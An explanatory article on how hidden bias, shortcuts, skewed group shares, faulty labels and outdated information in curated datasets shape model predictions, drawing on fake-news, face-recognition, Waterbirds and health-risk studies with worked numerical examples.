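# Hidden bias and outdated information in curated datasets, and how they reach model predictions

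## What a curated dataset is and how a model learns from it

A curated dataset is a collection of examples that people or programs have selected, cleaned and often labelled to train or test a machine-learning model. The examples may be news articles, loan applications, X-rays or photographs with captions. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "fake" for an article or "repaid" for a loan, and the model's task is to predict it for new examples. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) says that datasets always reflect the circumstances of their making, including who could afford the equipment, and that a different group with different tools would produce a quite different dataset even if it sought similar information. A model can carry the effects of those circumstances into its predictions, and the usual tests often fail to detect this.

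### From collection to reuse

The "Fake and Real News" corpus, also called ISOT, shows the stages on a small scale. It contains 21,417 genuine news articles, all from the Reuters newswire, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Researchers use it to train fake-news detectors and routinely report accuracy above 98%. Verma (2026) analysed the corpus in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* to find out why.

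The makers collected the two halves from separate sets of publishers and labelled each article by its source rather than by checking its claims. The next step is filtering, which uses a rule or model to decide which collected items stay. Verma's filters dropped very short texts and exact duplicates, leaving 38,826 of the 44,898 articles. Verma then split these at random into a training set of 27,177 articles from which the model learns, a validation set of 3,883 for choosing between models, and a test set of 7,766 held back to measure the result. People who build on such a corpus after its release inherit every earlier decision.

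At the scale of the web, programs do most of this work. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) describe how curators built CommonPool, a public collection of images with captions. The curators started from snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022, extracted image addresses and the text that site owners had attached to them, and downloaded 16.8 billion images. Automatic filters discarded sexual and toxic material, and a further pass removed images that also appeared in common test sets. That left 12.8 billion pairs, which the curators released as a table of links. Nobody looked at most of the pairs, and an automatic step can repeat the same mistake many times. Hong and colleagues estimate that the face-blurring tool missed real faces in at least 100 million images. Users have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets 2.2 million times.

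AI agents can now run the whole sequence. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory*, report a system that published 14 datasets in under 82 hours, at about $2.74 each. Other agents then completed prediction experiments on all 12 datasets they tried. But a dataset can be usable for training and still not match its description. A check against the sources found one dataset whose filters contradicted its description of the population it covered, and the system's reviewer had let it through.

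### Three kinds of model

A *classifier* takes an example and returns a label, usually with a probability. Verma's fake-news detector is one, and so is a program that predicts whether loan applicants will repay or default.

A *language model* takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). It learns to do this without human labels, because the next word in the text serves as the label. To make a chatbot, developers first train the model on a very large general corpus (pre-training), then shape how it answers (post-training).

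An *image-text model* learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP, the best-known example, converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training adjusts the conversion until an image's numbers are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. A user can then classify a photograph by checking whether its numbers are closer to those for "a photo of a doctor" or "a photo of a nurse". Image generators, which produce a picture from a caption, learn from the same kind of pairs.

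### What training minimises

In all three cases training lowers the average loss, the mean error over all training examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\ell$ the penalty for one prediction. A common penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. This penalty is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss would change if each number in $\theta$ changed slightly, shifts all the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

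The formula contains only examples and labels, so it has no term for whether a pattern holds outside the collection. If Reuters articles are all true and all open with a city name, relying on the city name lowers the loss as much as relying on evidence of truth would. The city name is what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no lasting connection with it. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), training that only minimises error will pick up shortcuts as long as they reduce it, and is biased towards them because they are simple. That work concerns cues that people can barely see, such as the traces of image compression.

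Verma treats each article as a pair $(s, c)$, where $s$ is the publisher's style and $c$ is the content that bears on truth. No publisher in the corpus has both true and false articles, so a rule that uses only $s$ and a rule that uses only $c$ can reach the same average loss. No quantity computed from this data can distinguish the two rules, and more articles of the same kind would not help.

Verma's experiments confirm this. They measured performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged. A classifier that saw only the subject field scored 1.000, because the real and fake halves use different subject names. A simple classifier that saw only the text scored 0.994. Removing the Reuters tag and the duplicates lowered the score only to 0.981, and it was still 0.926 after the thousand most telling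 words were deleted. Those words included "said" and the names of weekdays on the Reuters side, and "video" and "featured image" on the other. The classifier's shortcut was the overall style of writing, which can't be removed by filtering out particular words.

The problem also affected a stronger model, DistilBERT, a small language model that Verma adapted into a classifier. It beat the simple classifiers on the random split, scoring 0.999. But when the test articles came from subject categories absent from training, with the share of fake articles held equal, it scored 0.69, while the best simple classifier scored 0.94. This result from one small, untuned model cannot show that larger ones would do as badly. It does show that pre-training on general text, which might have made the model rely more on content, was not enough here.

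### Three senses of "bias"

People use "bias" for at least three things. *Statistical error* is a systematic gap between a dataset or a model's predictions and the reality they are meant to match. *Unequal treatment* means that groups of people get different outcomes or error rates. *Stereotyped content* is material that ties a group to a role or trait, such as an image collection in which nearly every nurse is a woman.

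A dataset can be biased in one sense and hardly at all in another. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. Stereotyped content raises a further problem, because someone has to decide what the right proportion would be. Even after that decision, a model trained on data with the chosen proportion may not reproduce it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that if a developer wants an image generator to show women in a profession as often as US labour statistics record them, giving the training data the same share of women is not sufficient.

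Unequal treatment needs a few measures, which an invented lender can illustrate. Its classifier approves applicants it predicts will repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) |
| Refused, though they would repay (false negative rate) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |
| Approved, though they would default (false positive rate) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
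| Approved in all | 620 (62%) | 420 (42%) |
| Correct predictions | 860 (86%) | 860 (86%) |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the positive answer is true. The false negative rate is the share of those people the model gets wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else it gets wrong. Accuracy is the same for both groups, but a creditworthy person in Group B is more than twice as likely to be turned away as one in the other group.

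The disparate impact ratio divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by the other's. Here it is 42/62, or 0.68, where 1 would mean equal rates. US employment guidelines set a threshold of four-fifths (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), and Raghavan and Kim (2026) note that many efforts to make algorithms fair refer to it. In their example, 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants succeed, giving a ratio of 74%, which is below the threshold. The threshold's legal standing has weakened, though the ratio is still useful for comparing rates. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced an opinion that the federal employment commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines is going to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

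It does not measure error, however. A perfect classifier would approve 60% of Group A and 50% of Group B, a ratio of 0.83. If Group B's base rate had been 40%, a perfect classifier would have scored 0.67 and failed the threshold. Emory and Grossman, in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026), hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. That claim seems too strong if unequal outcomes count as discrimination. It also depends on the labels being right, and labels that record past judgments may be wrong.

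Language models need a different yardstick, because they produce probabilities for words. Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is to the model:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the average loss per word, converted into a count of choices. If the model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been picking among four equally likely words each time. Low perplexity means that the text resembles the training data, so a false sentence in a familiar style can have a lower perplexity than a true one in an unfamiliar dialect.

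### Why ordinary testing misses the flaws

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The split helps detect memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training examples will fail on new ones. But curators usually take the test set from the same collection as the training set, and a random split copies the collection's flaws into both. On Verma's test set, the best simple classifier appeared to work, making 68 mistakes in 7,766 articles. It flagged 24 genuine articles as fake (a false positive rate of 0.6%) and passed 44 fake ones as genuine (a false negative rate of 1.2%).

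Verma then retrained the same kind of classifier on the full corpus and tested it on LIAR, a separately built set of 1,267 political statements rated by fact-checkers. Accuracy fell to 52%, below the 56% it would have scored by answering "real" every time. Verma's figures imply that the classifier flagged as fake about 62% of the statements that fact-checkers had rated half true or better. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so length and format may explain some of the drop. The result still suggests that the classifier had not learned to recognise falsehood.

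Images can carry strong signs of which dataset they came from. Liu and He trained a network to identify which of three large web datasets an image came from, and it was right on 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When they instead split a single dataset at random into several, the task quickly became intractable. An ordinary test set is like one of these random splits. It is indistinguishable from the training set, so a model's test score can't reveal what the two have in common.

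Researchers disagree about what the signature consists of. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) trace much of it to image resolution, which leaves marks even after every picture has been resized to the same dimensions. When they grouped images by content, without using dataset names, the groups matched the datasets at close to chance. This makes large differences in subject matter less likely but doesn't rule out smaller ones, since images may group by subject, such as beaches or dogs, before they group by source. The dispute changes little for testing, because resolution is also an incidental result of how a dataset was collected, and the held-out images share it.

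A separately built test set helps only if it doesn't repeat the pattern in the training data. VSI-Bench asks questions about the layout of rooms in videos, and *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that over half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Training questions generated from the same templates have the same pattern, so a model can score well on counting without using the video. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compares question-answering datasets that the field had treated as independent checks on SQuAD, a standard dataset. With two exceptions, models trained on those other datasets relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself, or more.

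### Outdated information

Outdated information is a form of the same problem, because the date or range of dates a dataset covers is also an accident of collection. Emory and Grossman list "temporal drift" among the forms of statistical bias and divide it into data drift and concept drift. In data drift, the mix of cases changes, as when a shop's customers grow older. In concept drift, the relation between example and answer changes, as when the same customers move their shopping online. A question such as who leads a country belongs with concept drift, because the right answer changes while the wording stays the same.

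Average loss also doesn't account for dates. A sentence that was true in 2015 counts as much as one that is true now, and if the old version appears more often, predicting it lowers the loss more. The old answer then counts as correct on a test set from the same period.

The natural remedy is to train the model on earlier examples and test it on later ones, but this finds only what changed between the two periods. Verma tried it on the news corpus, with the share of fake articles held equal. The classifier scored 0.991 on the later articles, the same as on the random split, because the publishers' house styles had barely changed between 2016 and 2017.

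## Groups and combinations that are rare in the data

Every example counts equally in the average loss, so a group's influence on a model depends on how many examples it supplies. Suppose a dataset divides into subgroups by some attribute, such as sex, skin tone or hospital. If subgroup $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ examples, its share is $\pi_g=n_g/n$, and sorting the sum by subgroup gives

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{g}\pi_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

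where $L_g$ is the average loss inside the subgroup. The adjustments that training makes divide in the same way, $\nabla L=\sum_g\pi_g\nabla L_g$. With shares of 95% and 5%, an adjustment that lowers the large group's loss by 0.01 and raises the small group's by 0.15 changes the total by −0.0095 + 0.0075, a fall of 0.002. Training makes the adjustment, although it hurts the small group fifteen times as much as it helps the large one.

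The effect is easy to compute for a model with one adjustable number, a correction $\theta$ added to a sensor's reading. The right correction is 10 for Group A, which makes up 95% of the data, and 20 for Group B, which makes up the other 5%. The reading doesn't indicate which group a person belongs to, so everyone gets the same correction. The average squared error is $0.95(\theta-10)^2+0.05(\theta-20)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=10.5$, the weighted average of the two right corrections. Group A's corrected readings are then off by 0.5 and Group B's by 9.5. With equal shares, the best correction would be 15, and both groups' readings would be off by 5. If the right correction were 10 for everyone, training would arrive at 10 whatever the shares.

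A test set from the same collection has the same group shares, so overall accuracy hides the small group's high error rate. If a model errs on 2% of the large group and 30% of the small one, its overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, and the resulting accuracy of 96.6% looks good. Relying on this figure also encourages developers to work on the large group when the small one needs more attention, because cutting the large group's error from 2% to 1% improves the overall figure by 0.95 points, while halving the small group's error improves it by only 0.75.

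### Gender Shades and later audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known demonstration, audited commercial software that guessed whether a face was male or female. It first examined two existing test sets using dermatologists' six-point scale of skin types. People with lighter skin (types I to III) made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for guessing age and sex. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A.

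They built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The figures are the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

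| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Looking at sex or skin tone alone would have understated the problem. Face++ misclassified 0.7% of darker-skinned men and 6% of lighter-skinned women, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women, so neither dark skin nor being female alone explains the last figure. The overall error rate also depended on the mix of people in the test set. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error on a test set with IJB-A's mix would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

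Image quality was another possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin tones varied widely. Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and made no errors on anyone else. The audit could not establish the cause. None of the companies described its training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the cause may be face shapes or styles of presentation that were scarce in that data, rather than skin tone itself.

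The products have changed since these figures were measured. Later audits mostly cover a different task, matching a face to a known person. In 2019, the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors and found that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, according to the trade outlet ID Tech Wire.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used it to search for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, in a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers for each sex and each of three ethnic groups. The results depended heavily on the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people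 who were not in the collection returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed some people who were in the collection. It found 98% of the Asian subjects, 91% of the white subjects and 87% of the Black subjects.

That software was an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). A newer competitor did much better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a wide range of thresholds at which the algorithm made no errors, and so had no gap between groups. At a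 far stricter threshold, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. Most of the test photographs were clear and well framed, so the perfect score may not carry over to poor footage. The results at these thresholds suggest that better algorithms can remove the gap in easy conditions while still separating some groups' faces less well than others'.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) gives auditors a test set, FHIBE, of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone pictured consented and reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. Across eight vision tasks, such as finding faces or tracing body poses, the largest performance gaps again appeared in combined groups. Models tended to do worst on people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry, but the pattern varied. One face detector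 did best on lighter-skinned people of Asian ancestry who use "she", and another on light-skinned people of African ancestry who use "she".

Detailed labels let Xiang and colleagues trace several performance gaps between groups to causes more specific than group membership. One detector missed more men than women largely because bald heads were hard to detect. Software that divides a face into parts did worse on older people mainly because it handled grey and white facial hair badly. Programs that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more between photographs. Xiang and colleagues argue that developers should address this last gap by making the model robust to changes of hairstyle instead of simply gathering more pictures of women.

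Rarity also limits the audits. The people in FHIBE fall into 1,234 combinations of pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images per combination. A model that makes no mistakes on nine independent images could still have a true error rate as high as about 28%, at the 95% confidence level. When Xiang and colleagues compared the best- and worst-served groups, they included only groups with at least ten people.

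### When a group's rarity matters

People often attribute such gaps to having too few examples of the group in the training data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by removing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation data of five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. The test sets still included everyone. They ran each experiment ten times and compared true positive rates, meaning the share of people with a favourable true label (such as "good credit risk", or "has a condition" where that leads to treatment) whom the model labelled correctly. The table shows the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

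| Dataset (group removed) | None removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (women) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Census income (unmarried people) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Reoffending (Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Violent crime by community (ethnicity) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Employment (non-white people) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Credit risk (people of 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
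| Chest X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Skin conditions (very dark skin) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Removing most of a group barely changed the gap, and removing all of it widened the gap significantly in only two cases. For unmarried people, the gap shrank. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues write in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the work, that the gap widens only when the group is missing entirely. But their table also shows a significant rise for the chest X-rays with just 20% of the women removed, although the rise with 80% removed was not significant.

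The finding seriously challenges the usual explanation, but its scope is limited. A stable gap can still be large, such as the 0.36 gap between married and unmarried people on the full data. Some results varied so much between runs (by 0.13 for credit risk) that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Ceccon and colleagues also used fairly simple models for the tabular data and older networks for the images. The tabular models were logistic regressions (the ones in the table), random forests and support vector classifiers, which gave similar results. The researchers urge readers not to treat the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, well-labelled examples from disadvantaged groups for testing first, since training on them often brings little improvement. Wrong labels for these groups did far more harm than missing examples.

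The sensor example helps explain how this can be consistent with the audits. When the features relate to the label in the same way for both groups, a rule the model learns from the large group also works for the small one. This is probably true of the employment data, where the true positive rates of both groups stayed almost constant even after every non-white person had been removed from the training set.

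A group's rarity matters when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome is different for that group. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it learns one rule for both, which will be closer to the larger group's. If it can tell them apart, a flexible model can learn a separate rule for each, but it needs enough examples from the small group to learn that group's rule accurately. The census data may contain a case of this. Its household role field has separate values for "husband" and "wife", so a model trained without women can't learn what "wife" implies about income. Ceccon and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it would fit the jump from 0.09 to 0.21 when the last women were removed from the training set.

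A group's share of the data is different from its number of examples. One percent of ten million photographs is 100,000, which may be plenty for learning a separate rule, while half of a hundred photographs is only 50, which may be too few. Removing a large group also shrinks the whole dataset. Women made up nearly half of the X-ray data, so removing them took away much of what the model could learn about disease in general. The true positive rate fell for both men and women, though further for women.

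### Rare combinations and shortcuts

A dataset can have many examples of every group and every setting but very few of one group in a particular setting. If nearly all the waterbirds in a collection appear on water, a model can learn to predict the label from the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of open water or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land.

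| Training images (approximate, except the 56) | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 180 | 3,500 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right. In the test set, half the birds of each type were on each background, so Sagawa and colleagues could measure accuracy on each combination separately. They used standard training on the bird images for ResNet50, a common image network pre-trained on other pictures. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average (with each combination weighted by its share of the training data) but only 60.0% on its worst combination.

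The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It could do so by memorising those 56 images and relying on the background for most of the others. Every subgroup's training loss was then close to zero, so minimising the average loss did not push the network towards a better rule. The shortcut was clearer when training stopped after a single pass through the data, before the network could memorise much. Average test accuracy was then 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%.

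Two datasets that were not built to show this effect gave similar results. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A network trained to recognise blond hair was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate on its worst combination of hair colour and sex, so more than a thousand examples were not enough to stop it from linking the two. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", and few examples have a second sentence that contains such a word and follows from the first. Accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst combination.

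Xiang and colleagues found the same kind of error when they tested CLIP, an image-text model, on FHIBE. CLIP relied heavily on hairstyle to predict gender and frequently misclassified men with long hair.

A model that reads medical images can use signs of which hospital an image came from, much as a model can use the background of a photograph. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported on networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues measured pneumonia detection by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A model trained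 on images from both places scored 0.93 on new images from the same two places and 0.82 on images from Indiana University. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored about 0.86 on the first test.

The drop at the third hospital doesn't prove that the model used this shortcut, since patients and equipment also differ. Deliberately adding a shortcut to the data gives clearer evidence, because researchers can vary it without changing anything else. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) did this with HAM10000, a set of photographs of skin lesions. They heavily compressed 1,000 pictures, more often those of malignant lesions than benign ones, and trained networks to recognise malignancy. They then tested the networks with the link reversed, so that every picture of a benign lesion was compressed and no picture of a malignant one was. As the link in the training data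 grew stronger, performance on this test fell rapidly, to well below chance. Networks that were only guessing would have scored at chance, so these networks were relying on the compression.

HAM10000 may contain a shortcut as well. Its images come from two sites, and when Pavlak and colleagues screened the dataset's attributes, they identified the source as the most worrying potential shortcut. It was easier to detect in the images than skin type or the presence of a ruler, and it gave more information about the diagnosis. They did not show that an ordinary model uses it.

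Such traces of origin are also common outside medicine. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros used a simple classifier to identify which of 12 popular image collections a picture came from, a test they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Liu and He recently repeated the test with three much larger and more varied web collections, and a better network could still tell them apart.

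Being able to detect which source an example came from does not harm a model's predictions when labels are spread evenly across sources. The model can use the source as a shortcut to the label when someone merges collections with different mixes of labels, for example by taking most of the sick patients from one clinic and most of the healthy ones from another. The fake-news corpus that Verma studied is the extreme case.

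### Resampling and training on the worst-served group

The most direct remedy is to gather more examples of the rare group or combination, but this can be expensive. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which they kept 10,318, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and a data platform. That is roughly $74 per released image, not counting the researchers' time. Consent, fair pay and detailed labels account for much of the cost, so developers could collect data for less if they gave some of these up.

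Resampling changes how often training uses each existing example. The usual version draws from each subgroup with equal probability, which replaces the shares $\pi_g$ in the average loss with equal weights. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land is then drawn about 60 times as often as each landbird on land.

Sagawa and colleagues went further and trained the model to lower the loss of whichever subgroup was doing worst:

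$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)$$

Unlike resampling, which fixes subgroup weights in advance, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them during training so that subgroups with high losses gain influence on the model. All subgroups start with equal weights. At each step, the program draws an example, raises the weight of its subgroup by an amount that depends on the loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the subgroup's new weight.

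Before comparing the methods, Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings for each that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is why the results for ordinary training are a little better than those above. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
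| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Equal sampling and worst-group training both greatly improved accuracy for the worst-served group on the two image datasets, but lowered average accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points. On MultiNLI, equal sampling lowered both worst-group and average accuracy, apparently because it put too much emphasis on a rare group and too little on the others. Worst-group training still raised the worst-served group's accuracy by 11 points there.

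These gains depend on stopping the model from memorising. When Sagawa and colleagues let the CelebA network train until it fitted every example, worst-group training scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training, because the worst training loss was already near zero. To avoid this, they had to stop training early or add a strong penalty on large values of $\theta$. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, the penalty cut worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit every image misclassifies those that contribute least to the average loss. With worst-group training, the same penalty brought the figure to 84.6%. Adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each subgroup's loss, to allow for models overfitting small groups more, raised it to 90.5%. Setting $C$ too high hurt the larger groups.

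Someone also has to know which groups to use and label every training example with its group. An imperfect choice of groups can still help. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the sex label and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. But lipstick closely tracks sex in that dataset. A shortcut nobody suspects, such as a trace of image compression, might not correlate with any recorded attribute.

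The Waterbirds results also benefited from a validation set in which each type of bird appeared equally often on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues point out that developers usually split the validation set off from the skewed training data. Splitting 56 rare examples this way would leave only a handful for choosing the settings.

Reweighting can't add variety either, so a model may do well on the particular rare examples it trained on and badly on others of the same kind. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests in which the mix of species within the rare Waterbirds group changed between training and testing. Most existing methods lost much of their worst-group accuracy. One of them, PDE, had slightly beaten the paper's own method on the original data, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the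 change. The paper's method, which is also designed to handle changes within each group, still performed well, although its designers chose the shifts that were tested.

Reweighting can't help when a combination is missing altogether. No publisher in Verma's corpus has both true and false articles, for example, so only new data can fill that gap. And if a model cannot fit two groups at once, changing the weights only moves error from one to the other. In the sensor example, equal sampling and worst-group training both give a correction of 15, which lowers Group B's error from 9.5 to 5 but raises Group A's from 0.5 to 5. To get both errors below 5, the developer would need an input that tells the two groups apart.

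## Labels that record past judgments or the wrong quantity

Reweighting groups or collecting more examples of them helps only if the labels are right. If the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, the model learns those errors. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, wrong labels harmed disadvantaged groups far more than missing examples did.

Labels go wrong in two main ways. Some are proxies, which record one quantity in place of the one that matters, such as arrests for crime or medical spending for illness. A proxy may track the real quantity well for one group and badly for another. Other labels are people's judgements, and people may judge the same words or conduct differently depending on who they think said or did it.

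Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use "label bias" for any dataset that records the outcome of interest with error. Random error does limited harm. If the label equals the true value plus noise unrelated to the features, the noise averages out over many examples and the model still ranks people correctly. Error that depends on who the person is can distort that ranking.

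### A worked example of under-recorded need

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients need extra care. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom need extra care. The label comes from past diagnoses, and doctors have diagnosed everyone in need in Group A but only 60% of those in need in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Recorded as in need (the label) | 200 (20%) | 120 (12%) |
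| Flagged by a model that fits the labels perfectly | 200 | 120 |
| In need but missed | 0 | 80 (40% of those in need) |
| Accuracy measured against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy measured against true need | 100% | 92% |

The test set has the same faulty labels, so the model gets a perfect score while missing 40% of the need in Group B. If $Y$ is true need, $Y'$ the label and $r_g$ the share of need that the records capture in group $g$, then

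$$P(Y'=1\mid g)=r_g\,P(Y=1\mid g)$$

which gives 1 × 20% for Group A and 0.6 × 20% for Group B.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the estimate of Group B's rate converges on 12% rather than 20%. It is typically within about one percentage point of 12% with 1,000 patients, and about a tenth of a point with 100,000. Nobody can find $r_g$ from the labels alone, because a group with 12% need and perfect records would produce the same data. To find it, the hospital would have to examine a random sample of Group B directly.

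A real model would usually produce probabilities, and the same fault would distort how it ranks patients. If a Group B patient's symptoms mean a 50% chance of need, a model trained on these labels learns 0.6 × 50%, or 30%. That patient then ranks below someone in Group A whose true chance is 40%. This happens only if the model can distinguish the groups, but deleting the group field may not prevent it, since an address or appointment history can reveal much the same information.

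### Health costs in place of health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, found this fault in a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the program's inputs, label and scores, along with data on the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

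The program used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the scheme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified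 for the scheme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

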